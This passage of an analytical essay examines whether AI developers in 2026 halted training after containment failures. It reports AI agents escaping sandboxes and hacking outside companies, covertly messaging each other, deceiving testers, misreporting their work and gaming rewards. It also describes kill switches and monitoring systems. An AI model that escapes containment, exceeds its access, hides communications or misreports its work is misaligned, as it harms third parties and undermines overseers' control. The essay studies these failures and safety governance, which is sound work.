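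OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months later. By then it had built a central service that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds, as OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. If the service fails, all model output stops until it is working again, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came before that decision. Control Room would have helped if a monitor had ordered the halt directly, as its design allows. If the monitor had only alerted people, they could still have taken the same two and a half hours to decide before starting the 35-second shutdown.

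By mid-November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and using its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. It had also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

### What OpenAI disclosed late

OpenAI's August 26 timeline is the best evidence of late disclosure, since the company had little to gain from publishing its mistakes. It dates the first unauthorised message between agents to May 12 and the first unauthorised internet access to May 26. OpenAI staff had described the agents' message board at a security conference on August 5, and Forlini later described it as unknown to OpenAI's employees. On August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen an agent using the board in May. OpenAI also released a technical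 report that day, from which Axios reported the June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue. It therefore took two to three months for the public to learn of these two missed chances to stop.

Hugging Face did not learn who was responsible for the break-in until about ten days after it happened, mostly because OpenAI had failed to notice what its models were doing. OpenAI linked the attack to its models only on July 20 and disclosed this publicly the next day. A week later, it added that its models had also accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. By late October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

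OpenAI was quicker to report the September incident, which became public within about a week, than to report that training had restarted. Training resumed on October 1, but OpenAI didn't announce this until October 23, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that its most advanced training was still on hold. A rival that had paused in response would have stayed idle without knowing that OpenAI was training again.

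### Did OpenAI stop?

The table puts the halts in order, including the brief one in early July.

| Episode | What triggered it | What stopped, and for how long | What kept running | What had to happen before work resumed | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service | Cybersecurity evaluations, for a few days at most | Not stated | Rebuilding the service and removing the agents' access | Containment failed again on July 8 |
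| Hugging Face, from July 19 | A security alert, eight days after the break-in | Evaluation runs and research runs with code or internet tools, for varying periods; the research model, with no return announced | All products | A safety check of each workload | Further work on Astra |
| August slowdown | Astra's test results and the Hugging Face incident | RL on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; some Astra work; the largest RL run, still on hold on August 18 | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and products | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, also more evidence of alignment | Release of GPT-6 Astra |
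| September 20 | An agent in training reached the internet | That model's training, for good; training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, for 11 days | Work on less capable models | Closing the gap and further attempts to break out | Frontier training resumed on October 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | The model's release, for good | Development from the same base model | A model that met OpenAI's standard for release | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

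OpenAI arguably showed real restraint. It halted valuable work, at what it called great cost, without an order from any court or regulator. The Preparedness Framework called for safeguards before work on Astra went further, but OpenAI had written that policy itself and could have waited for firmer proof that Astra was at the Critical level. It acted within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule this out. When announcing the August pause, Altman said the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The company also locked away one research model, gave up training another and withheld a finished product. A firm that cared only about speed would probably have repaired the sandbox and kept all three.

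Axios (2026) was more sceptical, noting in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that OpenAI was pausing some work and slowing some releases, as was its rival Anthropic in its own way, "but neither is stopping". What happened afterwards supports this. Every halt for which OpenAI announced a restart date lasted days or weeks, and more development followed each one. OpenAI gave up individual models but continued to build others like them.

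The repairs also have a poor record. The early July repair failed on the day OpenAI completed it. In August, OpenAI described new controls that would prevent any single breach from giving a model internet access, but noted that it had only started putting its stronger requirements in place. The September agent then escaped through a single gap. OpenAI responded by adding two separate layers of blocking, either of which would have stopped that agent. It had described this sort of protection in August, but the agent's training environment evidently didn't have it yet.

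Both accounts are right about the facts and differ mainly over what counts as stopping. OpenAI was unusually willing to interrupt its work for a technology company, but it didn't stop at all by the standard of 1(d). After the halts in July, it went on to develop and release Astra, a model it thought might be at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face incident, at the lower High level.

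OpenAI never promised to meet 1(d). It calls its approach "pacing", meaning that it holds development back until safeguards catch up and then restarts. It had already done this with a model that its employees used internally. IT Brief New Zealand quotes the company's explanation that limited access allowed it to pause when problems emerged, improve the safeguards and restore access after testing them. This is close to Goldstein and Robinson's idea of failing safely and trying again, but OpenAI's failures in July were not safe in that sense, because its models had broken into another company before anyone halted them.

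Whether this kind of pacing reduces the danger depends on what the company learns during each halt. OpenAI planned to learn about the models themselves by gathering evidence of alignment before the largest run. Its tests before the October restart mostly measured the strength of the barriers. OpenAI learned from them which gaps to close, but much less about how capable a model has to be before closing gaps no longer works.

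### How these halts differ from a self-shutdown

OpenAI's models got past their restrictions to finish their tasks, and kept going until people stopped them. None had shutdown as a goal. OpenAI lists hard tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the Hugging Face incident, because the agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. In Conitzer's design, an agent that could get past its restrictions would press the off switch instead of looking for answers on another company's servers.

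A self-shutdown should also come earlier, when the AI first gets through the inner wall and the outer wall is still intact. In July, OpenAI stopped its models after they had reached other people's real systems. The September halt came sooner and after much less damage, but the agent had already been talking to an outside chatbot.

If an AI shuts itself down, staff also don't have to decide whether to stop it, a decision OpenAI's staff found difficult. They saw warning signs in May and June and let the work continue, and in September they were unsure whether to end a run that should have ended by itself. But people still have to decide whether to restart the AI or build a stronger one, and the events of 2026 are more informative about that decision.

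These events suggest that a self-shutdown alone would delay a developer only briefly. OpenAI was training frontier models again within weeks of its models breaking into another company. A model that shut itself down and harmed nobody would give it less reason to stay stopped. One could reply that a self-shutdown is a clearer signal than a confusing security incident, and that OpenAI has shown it will act on a signal before any harm occurs. It did so in August, when it slowed work on Astra because of test results alone, but GPT-6 Astra was on the market less than two months later.

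## Did rival developers stop as well?

Assumption 1(d) covers everyone able to build a stronger AI, so OpenAI's pauses could satisfy it only if its rivals paused too, and they didn't. Anthropic postponed one large training run, for reasons it says were unrelated to any incident. There is no sign that any other rival halted training after a containment failure, whether OpenAI's or its own.

### What rivals built while OpenAI paused

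Chinese developers were already releasing models at shorter intervals when OpenAI's troubles began, as Chen (2026) reported on July 17 in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The testing firm Vals AI ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in days earlier. Moonshot can't switch off downloaded copies of K3 the way OpenAI can switch off Sol.

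In early August, Alibaba followed with Qwen3.8-Max, which appeared to match or exceed Anthropic's Fable 5. The Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) counts five major Chinese launches in eight weeks. Chinese developers had slowed by November, but Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) links this to a shortage of computing power, not caution.

SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, released Grok 4.6 on August 12 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), six days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in RL. Musk had planned to release a much larger model, Grok 5, in the first quarter of 2026, but SpaceXAI was still training it in early December. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) describes a rewrite of the company's training software that took six to eight months, which may explain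 the delay. On November 10, Musk conceded that his next model, Grok 4.8, was no match for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but he thought Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in two or three months.

SpaceXAI is training Grok 5 in a data centre that also supplies computing power to Anthropic, under an agreement for about 325,000 Nvidia processors. If Anthropic stopped training, SpaceXAI might be able to use some of those processors for its own models.

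Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after OpenAI paused its frontier training for the second time in two months. The release also came ten days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes. Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, on October 12. By then it had begun work on "larger and more scaled models", as Griffin (2026) reports in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

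A release date is weak evidence of what a company was doing that week, because training may have finished months earlier. Training dates are more useful, and some are available for Anthropic because it gave METR access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

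| 2026 | OpenAI | Its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| July | Halts evaluations and many research runs from July 19 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3; Anthropic finishes training Model 2 |
| August | Discloses a two-week pause in RL and keeps its largest run on hold | Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max; SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| September | Pauses frontier training on September 20 and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 and has finished training Model 3 by the end of the month |
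| October | Resumes frontier training on October 1 | Meta releases Muse Wonder; Google releases its first Gemini 4 models; Anthropic has finished training Model 4 by the end of the month |
| November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 but postpones its next pre-training run; Google releases Gemini 4 Neon; SpaceXAI continues training Grok 5 |

### What rivals did about their own break-ins

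Anthropic, Meta and Google all found that their own models had broken into outside systems during tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its evaluation runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. On July 30 it announced that Claude models had hacked three organisations, the first in April. The models were playing capture the flag, a security exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden information. They got into the real systems using basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, two of the organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins.

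Meta learned of its case from Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers. On August 5, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems. It blamed Irregular for accidentally leaving the model connected to the internet, and promised a full account once it had the facts. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) adds that the model reportedly made changes inside the other company's system. Irregular said the same fault had affected Anthropic's tests. It also said that the model hadn't escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, and that there were no remaining issues to fix.

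Google's models had broken into three companies in May, also during tests Irregular ran. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model had guessed or found passwords for websites it mistook for part of the test, and had stopped in all three cases. TechCentral.ie reports in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* that Google made sure the companies knew and worked with Irregular to change its tests.

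The public didn't hear about this until the Wall Street Journal reported it on September 18. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the only AI labs not to disclose a security lapse. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google didn't count the break-ins as misalignment because the model stopped when it identified the systems as real, and that Google saw no need for a public announcement because the companies had suffered no harm.

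None of the three developers announced a halt in training because of these cases. Anthropic kept training, since it finished Models 3 and 4 after its July 30 disclosure. The evidence about Meta and Google is less direct, but Meta released Muse Wonder less than ten weeks after confirming its break-in, and Google released its first Gemini 4 model about four weeks after the Journal's report.

One can defend these companies. Closing a gap that a tester left in the test environment is a sensible fix, and a model that goes through such a gap and guesses a password has shown less skill than the agents that got past OpenAI's restrictions. But closing the gap doesn't change what a model does once it is outside. Gemini stopped when it found itself in a real system, while Muse Spark exploited a flaw in one. A developer that sees only the tester's mistake could miss this difference between the models.

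The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access and disabled the companies' filters against hacking to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so nobody could blame what followed on a misconfiguration. Some agents acted against real people and organisations, including one that invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic thanked the institute and called for a broader conversation about how to test agents safely, while OpenAI stressed that the conditions were unlike ordinary use. Neither response included a pause, though OpenAI was already holding back some of its work because of the Hugging Face incident.

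### Anthropic was speeding up

METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving from mid-August to late October. It estimated that their benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI that helped with the research. It saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

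Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had estimated half that. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the estimates deserve less weight than the benchmark scores.

The 1.9 figure covers a whole year, so it doesn't directly show what happened after the Hugging Face incident. But Anthropic finished training its latest internal models between July and October, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If Anthropic had slowed down in the summer, those models should have lowered the estimate.

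An outsider could easily have missed this. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump at Mythos, progress hadn't accelerated. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic then redacted much of METR's evidence. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions meant that a rival deciding whether to slow down couldn't see how fast Anthropic was moving.

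Faster progress also weakens any plan that relies on an alarm, because a larger improvement from one model to the next is more likely to come without a warning. If models improve twice as fast, developers have to test them twice as often to keep the improvement between tests the same size.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic eventually delayed pre-training its next frontier model. Pre-training is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large body of data. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put this off by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

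Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. It also would not use a model that advances the frontier for research on more capable successors for 14 days after training it.

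Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. This makes the delay more impressive as a precaution but poor evidence for 1(d), which is about what people do after an alarm. Anthropic had kept training after alarms, including break-ins by its own models. The Hugging Face incident may still have had some influence, since in September Amodei named it and AI's growing role in building its own successors as the two developments that had hardened his views on slowing down.

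Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will be able to see when pre-training begins. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, describing it as a business risk in its stock market listing documents. Its products came out on time, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 arriving ten days before the shares began trading. But Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

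Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay has a commercial cost, but it is small compared with the acceleration that METR measured. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and progressed at 1.9 times the old rate for the other 46, it would still make about 1.7 times as much progress as in a full year at the old rate. In practice it would lose less than six weeks of progress, because the delay applies to pre-training and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models.

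Amodei doesn't favour a longer stop. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he thinks developers can make AI safe if they are careful enough. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to recognise that point. Conitzer's condition that people should be comfortable before they restart has the same weakness.

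### Why did the others carry on?

At a company-wide meeting in the second week of September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could slow its development, perhaps together with several other labs, but that some labs might not agree. The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes this to several people familiar with the meeting.

Amodei published his call for a slowdown the same week. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all expressed support, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei had specified that pacing didn't mean halting training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Their support therefore committed them to very little, and Google and SpaceXAI could keep building stronger models without breaking their word.

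Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, since it faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. The Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to work on safety and security, and that Zuckerberg wrote, "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that he also expected users to avoid agents that didn't follow their instructions.

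In October, Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that he was closer to seeing AI as something people can build responsibly "with normal guardrails", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. His argument works better for faults that customers notice than for a break-in at another company during a test, which even the victim may not notice.

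At least three things could explain how rivals acted after OpenAI's incidents. They may have been unaware of what had happened, thought only OpenAI was at fault, or seen a chance to get ahead.

Not knowing about OpenAI's incidents explains a few of the release dates. Moonshot released Kimi K3 before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, OpenAI's latest incident wasn't yet public, and Anthropic may not have known about it. But a lack of knowledge can't explain what developers did during the rest of the autumn. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Irregular says it warned all the relevant labs in late July about the flaws in its tests.

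Anthropic, Meta and Google could not easily believe that only OpenAI had a problem, since their own models had broken into other organisations. Meta and Google blamed the way the tests were set up, and if they believed that, they had no reason to stop training.

Anthropic's Amodei treated the Hugging Face incident as a warning about AI in general, arguing that a more capable system that behaved similarly could do far more damage. He thought that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Yet Anthropic kept training, so even a developer that understands the warning may not stop.

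It is harder to tell whether any rival saw OpenAI's pause as an opportunity, because a company that did would have little reason to say so. The rivals all seem to have carried on with plans they already had, and there is no evidence that any of them sped up because of the pause. Muse Wonder came at the end of a 14-month effort to rebuild Meta's AI operation. Musk had set out his plans for Grok 5 in November 2025, and Anthropic's acceleration began at about the same time. Chinese developers had started releasing models faster before OpenAI's disclosure.

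When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, Anthropic had an unusually good chance to hold back too. Zvi Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic release no new Opus or Mythos model until the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its models or another developer plausibly caught up. He thought Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic enough of a lead to wait. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about six weeks later. By then Meta was claiming that Muse Wonder beat Opus 5.5 on some legal, financial and coding tasks, and Google had begun releasing Gemini 4. So Anthropic could have accepted Mowshowitz's proposal and still cited an exception to justify the release.

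## What pushes a halted developer to restart, and do its own rules hold it back?

A company that has switched off its best model still has salaries to pay, investors to satisfy and customers who can go to a rival. Its leaders may also believe that the world is safer when they are the ones building AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were under all these pressures in 2026. They also faced employees and critics who wanted them to stop, and both had written rules on when to stop.

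### Losing ground to rivals

When Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, it lost the chance to release before OpenAI and didn't slow OpenAI down. It had trained the first version early that year but kept it from the public to do safety research, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* recounts. OpenAI was then thinking of launching a chat assistant in March 2023. In mid-November, Sam Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT before the end of the month, and Claude didn't reach the public until the following year.

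Customers can also leave quickly. When Anthropic had a run of problems in spring 2026, OpenAI courted developers frustrated with Anthropic and presented itself as the steadier choice, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). A company that halts a model for safety reasons gives its rivals a similar chance to win over its customers.

OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) has numbers that allow a rough estimate. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI was telling investors its revenue was running at $50 billion a year after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and that it expected $70 billion a year by the end of 2026. If all of this growth depends on new models and a pause postpones it by two weeks,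 OpenAI loses two weeks of the extra $20 billion a year, or about $0.8 billion. That is less than 2% of a year's revenue at the October rate. On the same assumptions, a one-year stop would cost $20 billion, and more if revenue would have kept growing past $70 billion.

The estimate leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the pause and never come back. That loss is probably small after two weeks and severe after a year, when rivals that were a few months behind would have moved well ahead. This may be why developers have accepted pauses of days or weeks but nothing longer. In a September post reported in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Altman wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that it does not mean stopping.

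### Investors and the stock market

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, the first frontier AI company to go public. It raised more than $107 billion, including private share sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). That valuation is around 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much expect a lot of growth, and much of it would presumably have to come from stronger models.

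These investors can't order Anthropic to restart a model, so on paper it could stop against their wishes. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026), the founders control shares with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The companies that bought shares privately have no votes.

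But the people who would decide on a halt would lose a great deal by it. The Paypers puts the combined stake of Anthropic's seven founders at about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and expects the listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. However, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it. That warning would make a later halt easier to defend, because shareholders would have bought in knowing the risk.

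OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026. Altman said a listing would be inappropriate while worry about the safety of advanced AI was growing, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) renunță la listarea la bursă în 2026* (2026). The decision may not have changed OpenAI's plans much, since its finance chief had told staff a month earlier that it could go public in 2027, or sooner if business stayed strong. OpenAI kept raising private money, reportedly at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It told investors that growth had sped up after it launched Astra, the model it had slowed down in August, so by October Astra was helping it raise money.

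### Computing power and the price of safeguards

Developers order computing power years ahead for the models they expect to build. Anthropic has about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's account of the company's filing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the company couldn't cover those payments, let alone salaries, without investors' money. It has enough of that money to get through a pause, but it has planned its spending around continued growth.

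In the short run, a halt in training needn't leave chips idle. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power. Assumption 1(d) allows a developer to keep selling the models it already has, so OpenAI could have moved chips from training to its customers. A shortage of computing power also makes restraint harder to interpret, because it gives a company a commercial reason to train less.

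Safeguards also use computing power. In the monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August, detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing power used for the model runs it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, ten days of monitored work would take 12. OpenAI won't bill its customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

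Monitoring that adds 20% to the computing a developer needs is a much smaller burden than not training at all, so a halted developer has good reason to accept it and restart. Whether that is safe depends on how much the monitors catch. They rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to reduce it. A rival that skips the monitoring can do 20% more work with the same chips.

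### The belief that careful developers should stay in front

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) describes their belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models, not just working on theory. If they are right, a careful developer that stops loses its influence to less careful ones. But any developer can make this argument, because nearly all of them think of themselves as the careful one.

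Altman has a related worry, that one lab could end up with too much power. Dropping out then looks dangerous because it leaves fewer companies at the front. Dario Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will take the lead is a version of the same argument. But he also estimates, according to StartupCafe, that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels could give the industry the time it needs to improve safety. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is about a ninth of one year.

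People can hold this belief and still be very pessimistic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade, and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. But he believes Anthropic is trying its best. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that he wrote this in support of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned because he saw OpenAI and Anthropic as "gambling with our lives". The two men agree about the danger, but only Coxon left. A shutdown event could divide a whole company in the same way, convincing some people that work must stop and others that they are needed more than ever.

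### Treating the incident as a fault to repair

An escape always involves some fault, and engineers are good at finding and fixing faults. OpenAI attributed the September escape to a configuration error. Before the October restart, its own agents exposed misconfigured services and flaws in open-source software, and it repaired those too (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*).

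Some of these repairs helped everyone. A flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool in popular web software, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They have since released one.

But engineers can finish fixing a list of faults, and restarting is then the obvious next step. It is much harder to say when they have understood why the agents kept trying to get out. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every, said in August that researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem had turned out to be older and more widespread than they first thought. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes him and lists similar cases elsewhere, including 19 unsanctioned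 actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded during its tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Repairing one environment can't be the whole remedy when models from several developers misbehave in different environments.

In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. But on September 2, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had also paused some training after the summer's containment failures. The pause can't have covered all training, because the company still finished training new models around that time.

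### Pressure from staff

A developer can't build frontier models without its researchers, which should give them a lot of power. In 2026 they used it mostly by resigning or speaking out. Some were leaving in protest in February, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Coxon's resignation post in September drew more than 150 million views. Two days later, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind went public with their own concerns, The Business Times reports.

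It is hard to show that the resignations changed what the companies did. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down in the same week that Coxon left, and Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown days later. The public alarm may have made both statements easier to make. But OpenAI had been pausing work since July, and Anthropic released its next model, Opus 5.5, two weeks after Coxon's post. A resignation also removes someone who would have argued against the next restart.

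On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately" pace AI development. They did not demand that their employers stop, and Anthropic joined the letter as a company, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Such a letter puts little pressure on an employer that willingly supports it. It may still have helped managers who wanted to slow down but feared losing their researchers, because it showed that many of those researchers wanted the same thing.

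Employees gave Axios stronger warnings in November. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that many employees doubted the companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* gives their two main worries: that RL can teach a model to cheat for rewards and get round its guardrails, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, they will "be able to trick us successfully" (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*).

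Some of these employees wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems were fixable. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". The article can't have caused Anthropic's six-week delay, because Anthropic had told investors about it in October, before announcing it six days after the article.

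Employees also discussed keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle course where a company sells access only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would protect the public from some misuse and still bring in money. It would not help with 1(d), because developers could keep training stronger models and use the unreleased ones to help.

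Fear among a company's leaders can also discourage a restart. Altman described the Hugging Face break-in as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Taken literally, he was asking for a slowdown at some point soon, which OpenAI could carry out without stopping.

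### Reputation and liability

Concern for its reputation was probably one reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, and it announced the cancellation shortly before its developer conference (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Customers would soon have noticed that the model misreported its own work and went beyond what they had asked for. But they can't see what a model does during training, so their opinion restrains a developer much less at that stage.

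A company can also improve its reputation by talking about restraint. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, pointed to a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Curi and colleagues quote him in their account of AI leaders who ask others to slow them down.

Investors' reactions are harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price. They first fell below that price in early trading on November 24, the day Axios published its article. IBTimes UK mentions both events without linking them, and technology shares had been falling since early October. Even if the warnings lowered the price, it isn't clear which way that would push the company, because investors might want either stronger safeguards or a new product.

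Legal liability gives developers a reason to build better sandboxes, because a company may have to pay for the damage when its model breaks into someone else's systems. It gives them much less reason to stop development. If a model shuts itself down inside the sandbox, nobody has suffered a loss they could sue over. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than it has, however much harm it causes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which few companies could pay for.

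### OpenAI's promise to halt

A written promise could help because a company makes it before the pressure begins. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of them, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the framework also requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

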